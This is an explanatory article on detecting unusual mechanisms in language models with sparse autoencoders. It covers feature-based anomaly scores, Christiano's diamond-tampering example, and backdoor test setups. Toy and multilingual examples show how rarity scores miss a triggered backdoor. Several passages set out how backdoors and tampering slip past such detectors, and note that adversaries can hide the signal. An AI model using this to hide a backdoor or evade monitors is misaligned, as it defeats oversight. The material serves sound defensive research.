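# Unfamiliar inputs and unexpected mechanisms in anomaly detection with sparse autoencoders

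## Dictionary features, anomaly scores and the meaning of a different mechanism

Anomaly detection means finding the cases in a dataset that do not belong with the rest. For a neural network, a detector usually starts from a *trusted set*, a collection of inputs on which people assume the network works normally, and flags later inputs that differ too much from it. Instead of comparing the raw text or images, the detector can compare the network's *activations*, the long list of numbers that the network computes from an input at each layer.

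A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, simpler network that makes activations easier to read by rewriting them as a short list of active *features*, many of which have a recognisable meaning. If an input activates features that never appeared on the trusted set, something about the input is new, but the network may still have processed it in the usual way. A network can also process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. An input's *statistical novelty* is how improbable its activations are, given the trusted set. The *mechanism* is the causal path through the network's components by which the input produces its output. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the attempt to flag unusual mechanisms, and SAE features are one tool researchers have tried for it.

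### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

When a language model reads a sentence, its state at a given layer and token (a word or piece of a word) is a vector $x$ with perhaps several thousand entries. Single entries rarely mean anything on their own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) works from two hypotheses about why. The first is that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The second is that they fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

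The SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$ in a large dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum, in which $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$:

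$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

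Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. About 65% of the features in that dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

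The penalty above is one of several ways to enforce sparsity. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), the penalty also shrinks the activations of the features that remain active. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a feature stays off. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features per input and set the rest to zero, while BatchTopK SAEs fix the total across a whole batch. The choice matters for a detector because, under TopK, a strange input cannot have more active features than an ordinary one, so it can stand out only by which features are active and how strongly.

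No type of SAE is guaranteed to recover every concept. Different architectures make different assumptions about how concepts are structured, and according to the Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, these assumptions affect which concepts an SAE can recover at all. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a dictionary may split one concept over several features, or a specialised feature may absorb a broader property. For example, a general "bird" feature may stay off for penguins because the "penguin" feature already carries the information. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

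### Three scores

The simplest way to turn features into an anomaly score is to count the active features that were never active on a trusted input. If $A(x)$ is the set of features active on an input $x$, and $A_T$ is the set active on at least one trusted input, the score is $|A(x) \setminus A_T|$. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) call this the $L_0$ distance in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The score does not reflect how strongly a new feature fires, and it depends heavily on the size of the trusted set. For example, a harmless feature that fires on one input in ten thousand has about a 90% chance of being absent from a trusted set of a thousand inputs.

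A second family of scores measures distance from the trusted average. The Mahalanobis distance of a vector $z$ is

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the trusted mean and $\Sigma$ the trusted covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues used it as an anomaly score in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), though on the outputs of small classifiers rather than on SAE features. With a million features, $\Sigma$ would have a trillion entries, far more than any realistic trusted set could pin down. Johnston and colleagues get around this by treating the features as independent, which leaves only the variances $\sigma_i^2$:

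$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(f_i(x)-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

Rare features dominate this sum. Take a feature that is simply on or off, and on for one trusted input in ten thousand. When it fires, it alone puts the input at a distance of about 100, whatever it stands for and whether or not the model makes any use of it. (A feature that never fired on the trusted set has zero variance, so any implementation needs a minimum value for $\sigma_i$ or some rule for leaving the feature out.)

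Treating features as independent also discards information about which ones occur together. Suppose two features are each on for half of the trusted inputs, and exactly one of them is on for each trusted input. An input with both on is unlike anything in the trusted set, but its independent score is $\sqrt{2}$, the same as for every trusted input, because each feature is often on by itself. The full covariance matrix would expose the combination, because the sum of the two features never varies in the trusted data.

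The third score is the reconstruction error, $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, which should be large if the dictionary has no good sparse description of an activation. But the error is not small even on ordinary text. The physics and AI institute IAIFI describes it as the "dark matter" of SAEs, and the 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet means that up to 35% of the variance may be unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites evidence that much of the error is linearly predictable, which suggests that it includes structure the SAE failed to learn. A detector therefore has to compare the error on a new input with the errors on the trusted set.

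All three scores are limited because their formulas don't include the network's output. If someone kept the activations from layer 12 but replaced every later layer with a different network, the scores would stay the same even if every answer changed. The scores do reflect the work of the earlier layers, so an unusual computation there may well leave a trace. But they don't measure whether the later layers use an unfamiliar feature, ignore it, or treat it like a familiar one.

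Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The result depends on which inputs the experimenter labels as anomalous, so a high AUROC under one labelling is little evidence of a high AUROC under another. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) label an image as anomalous if it comes from outside the distribution on which a classifier trained. Their score compares the image's SAE features with the average features of the class that the classifier predicts. On a vision transformer, it reaches an average AUROC of 0.924 across test sets with unfamiliar content, against 0.894 for the best of seven earlier methods. On an older convolutional network,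 the lead shrinks to 0.003. Johnston and colleagues instead label inputs by whether a model has switched to a faulty rule, and there the count of unseen features performs anywhere from near-perfectly to no better than chance, depending on the task.

### Anomalies missing from the dictionary's training data

On an AI safety forum, one participant raised the more basic objection that an SAE learns its dictionary from a dataset, so the dictionary could represent an anomaly only if that dataset contained it. This would defeat the purpose of using an SAE to detect the anomalies people worry about most, such as a model misbehaving for the first time after deployment.

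One reply was that a missing feature should show up as unusually bad reconstruction. Erik Jenner, a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, asked why an SAE would then beat a dense autoencoder, which passes activations through a narrow layer. If the detector uses the sparse codes only to reconstruct the activations, any limit on capacity might work as well. The answer he got was that a dense autoencoder loses whatever lies outside some low-dimensional surface, while a sparse one loses whatever a few dictionary entries cannot express. Which loss is more informative depends on how the underlying network generalises and on the kind of anomaly.

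Jenner also suggested two ways around the objection. If there is untrusted data containing unlabelled anomalies, one could train the SAE on all the data and use only the trusted part to establish which features are normal. Alternatively, one could train on normal data alone and look for changes in the correlations between features or, at the extreme, in the circuits that connect them. He was unsure that it would work, since SAE features might help people explore a network by hand and still be the wrong units for detecting anomalies. Another participant expected circuits to catch some anomalies but wondered how well they would work against adversarial ones.

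The evidence on this dispute is mixed. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text had no features for refusal (a chat model declining a request), while SAEs trained on chat data did. The training data can therefore determine whether a dictionary covers a behaviour at all. But Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text and found that the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on pictures of the bridge. The model evidently used the same direction for both, so the dictionary could learn it without images.

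The objection therefore holds for anomalies that need a direction the dictionary lacks. An anomaly can also consist of familiar features in a new arrangement. The dictionary then represents every part of it, so the count of unseen features stays at zero. Jenner's second suggestion, which involves circuits, targets this case. It also changes the question from whether an input has unseen features to how its features act on each other and on the output.

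### Christiano's definition

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 article by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses that question directly. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents. The article's main example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a machine-learning system predicts what they will show over the next hour. Sometimes it predicts a diamond on screen because the diamond will still be there, but it might also predict one because somebody will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The predicted images can be identical, so inspecting them does not distinguish the two cases.

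Christiano proposes to start from cases without tampering and explain why the model predicts a stable image there. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that photons keep reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Now suppose that a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image is still stable, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The original explanation no longer applies, which is the signal to look for.

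In the abstract version, $f$ is the model together with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set, $f(x)$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Given a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the trusted set, and how much from new ones. Say that the average prediction is 0.70 and the new one is 0.99. If the usual reasons account for 0.27 of the 0.29 difference, there is little to worry about. If they account for 0.02, almost all of the model's extra confidence comes from somewhere else. The probability of $x^*$ itself appears nowhere in this comparison. Christiano makes the point explicitly: a model may behave normally on an outlier, and it may behave anomalously on an innocuous input taken from the trusted distribution.

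He also sketches how a detector might use such an explanation when several reasons contribute. Suppose three reasons produce 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, and "bad" reasons make up at most 1% of the trusted set. Any collection of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases might then be the full set of good ones. Two collections qualify, one with the first two reasons and one with all three. The detector judges each new prediction by whichever qualifying collection explains it worst. A prediction that rests on the first reason passes because both collections contain that reason, while one that rests on the third fails because the smaller collection leaves it out. The result depends on how finely the reasons are divided, which is in dispute.

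ARC acknowledges in its post that it lacks an adequate definition of "explanation", and names two candidates. One is ARC's own theory of heuristic arguments, which estimate a model's behaviour without proving anything about it. The other is causal scrubbing, from Redwood Research, which tests a proposed explanation by intervening on the model.

Christiano recommends using backdoors for experiments in the meantime. A *backdoor* is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. The experimenter trains a model to do a task on clean data and to produce large outputs on a second, backdoored dataset. The detector must recognise inputs whose output is large because of the backdoor. This setup gives two clearly different mechanisms for the same kind of output, and the experimenter knows which is at work. It is also easy to create in very small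 models. The experimenter can make the test hard by requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses the backdoor.

Backdoors are artificial, though, so he adds a list of more natural cases, each with a behaviour $X$ and two mechanisms, $A$ and $B$, that can produce it. In one, $X$ is a story character answering a factual question incorrectly. Under $A$, the model does not know the answer, while under $B$ it treats the character as someone who does not know it or who would lie. The detector gets many examples of $A$ and has to notice when a wrong answer comes from $B$, even if the story contains no rare word or odd topic.

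### Testing what causes an output

Researchers have no general theory of explanation, so they study mechanisms mostly by changing something inside the network and watching the output. In an *ablation*, they remove the contribution of a component or feature by setting it to zero or to its average. In *activation patching*, they copy an activation from one run into another. For example, if copying activations from a prompt about France's capital into a run on a prompt about Germany's capital changes the answer from Berlin to Paris, those activations carry something that the answer depends on.

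Both take many runs if there are many components to test. *Attribution* methods estimate the contributions more cheaply. Attribution patching, for instance, uses the gradient of the output to approximate what a patch or ablation would do:

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla_x f \cdot (x' - x)$$

where $x'$ is the altered activation. Johnston and colleagues feed such estimates to their detectors in place of activations, which brings the output into the anomaly score. The score still measures distance from the trusted set, but now it is the distance between patterns of influence.

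If an experimenter edits an SAE feature and replaces the model's original activation with the decoder's output, the replacement also removes the reconstruction error, so the measured effect combines both changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues remedy this by adding only the change from the edit to the original activation $x$, giving $x' = x + D(z' - z)$, where the matrix $D$ holds the feature directions and $z$ and $z'$ are the feature activations before and after the edit.

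Even a clean intervention can mislead. In a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, which the survey discusses, the patched direction combines a part that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with a normally dormant part that does have one. The patch carries the signal from the first part to the second, so the answer changes by a route that the model did not use before the experiment. Conversely, ablating a feature that the model uses may change nothing, because a second pathway does the same job. A successful edit therefore shows what the edit does, but showing how the model behaves without it takes more work, such as testing alternative pathways.

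### Crossing the two distinctions

A model can process either a familiar or an unfamiliar input through a normal or an abnormal mechanism, so there are four possible combinations. In a made-up example, a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and on a trusted set of ordinary English reviews it responds to the reviewer's tone. The model also has two backdoors, and either trigger produces the label "positive".

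| | Normal mechanism | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An English review praises the acting, and the model responds to the praise. | An English review contains both "Friday" and "umbrella", words that are common in the trusted set but never occur together there. The pair triggers the label. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A Welsh review praises the acting, and the model responds to the praise as it would in English. | A review contains a meaningless string of characters that triggers the label. |

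A count of unseen features will probably flag both reviews in the bottom row and neither in the top row. This is correct for the plain English review and the meaningless string, but it falsely flags the Welsh review and misses the one with "Friday" and "umbrella". The count could still catch that review if the backdoor creates a feature of its own, and a score that tracks pairs of features could treat the combination as new. Whether an input is familiar therefore depends on the score, the dictionary and the trusted set.

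The grid also shows how a benchmark can make a detector look better than it is. If every normal test input resembles the plain English review and every anomalous one contains a meaningless string, a detector of unfamiliar inputs and a detector of different mechanisms can both reach an AUROC of 1. Only the Welsh review and the "Friday" and "umbrella" review would distinguish the two detectors.

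## A worked example in which rarity and mechanism come apart

A fictional toy model with five features is enough to show how a rarity score can rank inputs in the wrong order. The model answers questions and translates text, mostly for people who write in English. Its frequencies are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Frequency $p$ in trusted data | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.9 | 0.105 |
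| Question answering | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Translation request | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| French output | 0.03 | 3.507 |
| Welsh text | 0.0001 | 9.210 |

The French-output feature is active when the model is about to answer in French. In the trusted data, this almost always follows a translation request. The frequency for Welsh happens to be realistic. Vaughan (2025) reports in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* that Welsh made up 0.0094% of a September 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a foundation that collects web pages.

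### Three inputs and their scores

The score of an input $x$ is a sum over its active features, $A(x)$:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i \in A(x)} -\ln p_i$$

A feature that is always active adds nothing to the score, and each tenfold drop in frequency adds about 2.3. Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, proposed a score of this kind for tables of data. It treats the columns as independent, which makes it fast. On a million rows with 15 columns, it took 38 seconds, while a common method based on neighbouring points took almost 24 hours. A backdoor can violate an assumption that Goldstein and Dengel say underlies anomaly detection in general, which is that the features of anomalies differ significantly from those of normal cases.

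The example uses three inputs. The first is a question in Welsh, which the model answers through the same steps it would use for a question in English. The second is a request in English to translate "good morning" into French. The third is a question in English about the height of Ben Nevis, and it begins with the word "kindly", which triggers a backdoor that makes the model answer in French. Researchers have trained some real models with similar language-switching backdoors. The dictionary has no feature for the word "kindly".

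| Input | Active features | Score | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh question | Welsh text, question answering | 9.4 | Normal |
| Request for French | English text, translation request, French output | 6.6 | Normal |
| Backdoored question | English text, question answering, French output | 3.8 | Different |

The only input with a different mechanism has the lowest score of the three. Any threshold low enough to flag it also flags the other two.

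Other formulas give the same order. All five features occur in the trusted data, so a count of unseen features is zero for every input. The distance that treats features as independent, which Johnston and colleagues used, is about 100 for the Welsh question, 7.4 for the request and 5.7 for the backdoored question. A closer relative of the toy score comes from Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, who add the reconstruction error to a sum over features:

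$$\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $p_i$ is its frequency in the SAE's training data, and $s$ is the median reconstruction error on those data. If every active feature in the toy example has activation 1 and the frequencies are unchanged, the second term is 7.8 for the Welsh question, 4.2 for the request and −0.1 for the backdoored question. The last value is negative because a feature that is active more than half the time lowers the sum.

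Despite this, the toy score could do very well on a benchmark. An ordinary English question scores only 0.3, and about 97% of trusted inputs score below the backdoored question, so the AUROC is about 0.97 if the experimenter draws the normal test inputs at random from the trusted data. With the same model, backdoor and score, the AUROC is 0 if the normal inputs are all Welsh questions and requests for French.

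### What switched on the French-output feature

The request for French and the backdoored question both activate the French-output feature, and in both cases it adds 3.5 to the score. The difference lies in what activated it. Suppose the toy model computes the feature as

$$F = \max(T \cdot N,\; C,\; K)$$

where each variable is 1 or 0. $T$ stands for a translation request and $N$ for French as the target language. $C$ is 1 if the correct answer to a question is itself a French phrase, and $K$ is 1 if the input begins with "kindly".

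For the request, $T$ and $N$ produce the French output, and ablating the translation-request feature drops $F$ to 0. The same ablation doesn't change $F$ for the backdoored question, because $T$ is already 0 there. Replacing "kindly" with "please" in that question switches $F$ off. The score depends only on the value of $F$, so it is the same whichever term made that value 1.

This account still assumes that the French-output feature causes the French answer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines that assumption in a toy model whose true features are known. One type of SAE recovered them with a precision of 1.00, but the paper still treats the match as a correlation until someone switches a feature off or on and measures the effect on the output.

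In a real network we have no formula for $F$, and it may be hard to tell which cause was responsible. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test for prime numbers to illustrate this difficulty. The test picks a number $a$ smaller than $n$ and passes $n$ if $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, but some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass, for a different reason. For example, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor minus one) all divide 560.

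Better tests can separate the two, but knowing the Fermat test does not give an obvious way to find those tests. Christiano, who wrote the article, knew of no clearly distinct pair of mechanisms without an efficient test to tell them apart. But he put only about a 20% chance on there being a true general theorem strong enough to rule out the camera tampering in his diamond example.

### Scoring pairs of features

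An obvious repair is to score combinations. Question answering and French output are each fairly common, but they rarely occur together in the trusted data. Suppose they do so once in 100,000 inputs, that French output without a translation request is otherwise absent, and that the other pairs below occur as often as independence would predict. A pair score adds $-\ln p_{ij}$ for every pair of active features, where $p_{ij}$ is the share of trusted inputs with both features active:

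- The Welsh question has one pair, with a frequency of 0.00008, and scores 9.4.
- The request for French has three pairs, with frequencies of 0.045, 0.027 and 0.03, and scores 10.2.
- The backdoored question has three pairs, with frequencies of 0.72, 0.027 and 0.00001, and scores 15.5.

The backdoored question now has the highest score, but another English question can match it. When asked "What does a waiter in Paris say when he brings the food?", the model answers "Bon appétit" because that is the correct answer, so $C$ is 1 and $K$ is 0. The active features are English text, question answering and French output, as for the backdoored question, so the pair score is again 15.5. All five features have the same values on both questions, so no function of these features can separate them, including a score based on triples.

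The waiter question is a clear false alarm if the trusted data include a few questions like it. If they include none, the route through $C$ is new, and even a perfect detector of new mechanisms would flag it. ARC discusses this problem in the diamond example. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever defence against a robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe, and a detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. Detecting a new mechanism is therefore a separate task from deciding whether it is harmful.

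Pair scores give mixed results on ordinary data. *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (Islam, 2025) added them to Goldstein and Dengel's method and compared the two versions on 17 datasets. The AUROC rose on ten, fell on six and stayed the same on one. It rose from 0.70 to 0.85 on a glass dataset but fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on a dataset of handwritten digits.

The widest of those datasets had 274 columns. SAE dictionaries have far more features, and a single input with 300 active features has 44,850 active pairs. Many of those pairs would probably be absent from any realistic trusted set, so harmless inputs would also contain new combinations.

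### What one layer's activations cannot determine

The five features leave out a lot of information, but a larger dictionary or a better score on the same layer would not solve the problem. Even a score on the layer's complete activations $h(x)$ does not measure what the later layers do with them.

Two models can have identical early layers but different later weights. In the first, the later weights turn the activations for the Ben Nevis question into the correct height. In the second, someone has retrained the later weights so that the model gives a false height whenever the activations encode the word "kindly". The question produces the same $h(x)$ in both models, as does every trusted input, so the feature frequencies, averages and alarm threshold are also the same. The detector must therefore flag the question in both models, which is a false alarm in the first, or in neither, which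 misses the changed mechanism in the second.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the underlying reason. Dictionary methods break down the activations that a network's mechanisms read and write, while the weights and nonlinearities implement the mechanisms. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to find a feature's connections, comparing its encoder direction with the model's input tokens and its decoder direction with the output tokens. This shows which words tend to switch the feature on and which words it makes more likely, information that a frequency count doesn't contain.

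Moving the detector to a later layer can help, because the retrained weights may have changed the activations there. But different causes can also produce the same later activations, as they do for the French-output feature. Monitoring every layer helps further, but a detector would still have to determine which activations caused which others, and it cannot do that from their frequencies alone.

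The argument does not establish how often unfamiliar inputs and unexpected mechanisms occur together in practice. Training shapes the early and late layers jointly, so a backdoor may well disturb the activations before it affects the output. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that activation-based detectors generally rely on such a disturbance, and that an adversary can hide it.

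*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares how often features fire with whether they have a causal role in the output, across 20 SAEs. The overall rank correlation is 0.24, but it varies by SAE type. It is 0.74 for TopK SAEs, where common features are more likely to be causal, and between −0.70 and −0.10 for the three other types, where rare features are more likely to be causal. The paper attributes the TopK result partly to how that design links a feature's firing rate to its average strength, which affects the estimate of causal importance. A detector that gives rare features more weight may therefore emphasise causally important features with one type of SAE and less important ones with another.

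### How many alarms would be correct

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 inputs, of which 10 are backdoored and 20,000 are unfamiliar but harmless. The rates at which it flags each group are again made up.

| Group | Inputs | Flag rate | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Unfamiliar but harmless | 20,000 | 95% | 19,000 |
| All others | 979,990 | 0.1% | 980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 19,985 |

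Only 5 of the 19,985 flags are correct, or about one in 4,000. A flag still makes a backdoor 25 times as likely as it was before. But the detector flags a higher proportion of harmless unfamiliar inputs than of backdoored ones, so if a reviewer already knows that an input belongs to one of those two groups, a flag makes a backdoor less likely.

This is the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while overlooking how rare the target is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a similar case in computer security. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means only about 2% of alarms are real. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate must fall to 0.001%. Axelsson expected security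 staff to learn to ignore a system that was wrong most of the time.

In the toy case, catching all ten backdoored inputs would raise the share of correct flags only to about one in 2,000. If the detector still caught five but flagged unfamiliar harmless inputs at the same 0.1% rate as other harmless inputs, it would raise 1,005 flags, and about one in 200 would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only five of the 999,990 harmless inputs.

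## New languages and code: rare features in shared computation

The toy example assumed that the model answers a Welsh question through the same steps as an English one. Experiments on real language models support a version of this assumption for several languages. Some components track which language the model is reading and writing, but the model does much of the remaining computation with components it also uses for English. There is less evidence that this holds for code.

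### One question in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. They replaced the MLP blocks with this transcoder, which had 30 million features, and estimated how strongly each active feature drives other features and the answer. They call the resulting diagram an *attribution graph*. The graph describes the modified model, which may not faithfully match the original, so they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

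The three graphs have the same broad layout. Early features on the word "small", "petit" or "小" represent size. On the last token of the prompt, antonym features then help turn "small" into "large". In parallel, other features track the language, using cues such as an opening quotation mark in a French text, and steer the answer towards the English, French or Chinese word for "large".

The features for size and antonyms are mostly independent of the language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 are active on all three prompts. Only 10 remain in all three graphs after the researchers prune weak contributions, so even among these features, the influential ones vary a good deal from prompt to prompt.

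Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Operand.** They replaced the size features with temperature features from an English prompt about "hot". The model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
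- **Output language.** They replaced the early features that detect one language with those for another. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

The researchers set the synonym features to six times their usual activation, and the edit began to work only at about four times in all three languages. The graphs also omit part of the computation, because the antonym features act by changing where the model attends, and the method holds attention fixed. The researchers got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case therefore shows that a model can share a computation between languages, but not how often this happens.

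Lindsey and colleagues did not run an anomaly detector, but their edits suggest how a rarity score would respond. Suppose the trusted set is entirely in English and includes questions about both synonyms and antonyms. Replacing the English language features with French ones raises the count of unseen features, although the model still computes an antonym in the same way. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features changes the computation, but the edit itself does not raise the count because the trusted questions also activate synonym features. A distance score might react to the sixfold activation, but that is a side effect of the experiment.

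### How much the languages share

To see whether the antonym case was typical, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of features, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The baseline was the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers overlapped more. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for pairs that do not share an alphabet, English with Chinese and French with Chinese.

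Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap grows with the length of the text, which could mean that weak, spurious activations or features unrelated to meaning were inflating the measure. They found more overlap between the last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs than between the first, and the reverse for unrelated paragraphs. Both results fit the idea that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. They present this as preliminary work, but if it holds, a score based on the share of unfamiliar features would probably be higher for a short French message than for the end of a long French letter.

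Such overlap shows only that the same features fire. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features have effects. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya 23, and studied concepts such as gender, number and tense in 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that detects the concept from the activations. They then used attribution patching to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

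The overlap between these top features reached 50% for some concepts, which means the two languages shared about 21 of their 32 top features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Ablating every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the Llama 3 probes' average performance to 61%, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%.

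A probe is added to the model, so its failure does not show that the model itself depended on the features. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature often changed one grammatical concept in the translation, such as its tense, and rarely changed others. For some concepts, changing a single feature had too little effect, and some edits produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the model's output text.

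Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared features simply reflect the dominance of English in training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, they trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers had the most multilingual features whatever the mixture, even in a model trained without English. The pattern also appeared in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, but not in models with only four layers. Switching off the late-layer features for one language and adding those for another made the answer in the new language much more likely, though getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments.

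### What a rarity score would report

A detector that reads only the middle layers may still raise false alarms, even though those layers do so much shared work, because their activations also reveal which language the input is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over each sentence and trained a classifier to name the language, using 5,000 sentences from each of about 200 languages. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at each of the 16 layers, compared with about 0.005 for random guessing.

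Another experiment used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. Even in layer 8, 98% or 99% of the sentences in each language were closer to their own language's average than to that of either other language.

Martins and Dunn present this as a challenge to the idea of language-independent middle layers, but they don't rule out shared concepts there. Harrasse and colleagues found mostly multilingual features in the middle of the same model. The two results are compatible because a classifier needs only a few directions that differ between languages, however many others are the same. The classifier's success also doesn't show whether the model uses the language information at each layer, but a rarity score would respond to that information either way.

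The features that Harrasse and colleagues found for output languages could cause particularly large scores. A small number of them fire on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a trusted set is in French and that ten features are on for every French input and off for all others. In the toy score from the previous section, each feature adds 4.6, so together they add 46. The distance that treats features as independent is about 31 from these ten features alone, compared with 10 from a single one. Both scores count the same fact, that the input is in French, ten times. Using a full covariance matrix would account for the ten features always occurring together and reduce the distance to about 10.

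Brinkmann and colleagues found that their SAEs, trained on mostly English text, also reconstructed other languages effectively. With such SAEs, a question in a new language could activate many rare features but have an ordinary reconstruction error. None of these studies measured an anomaly score, so all of this is inferred from the features they found.

### Code and new subject matter

The best causal evidence that features are shared across subjects comes from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps the model add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature is active in some academic citations. In one, the model must give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 36 + 1959 = 1995.

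Suppressing the feature changed the prediction. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the expected last digit. The model therefore predicts the citation year by combining a feature it also uses for plain arithmetic with features that represent when the journal began. A detector whose trusted set contained only sums would probably flag the journal features.

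Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model completes the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also feed into features that use 9 as an intermediate step in the multiplication. This suggests that the model reuses its ordinary addition features in code. The evidence is weaker than for the citation because it comes only from the graph, with no intervention to confirm it.

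*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) describes three tests that would provide stronger evidence. A set of features is sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in a language with little training data, necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in a language with plenty, and specific if comparable random features do not have the same effect. Researchers could apply the same tests to code and ordinary text.

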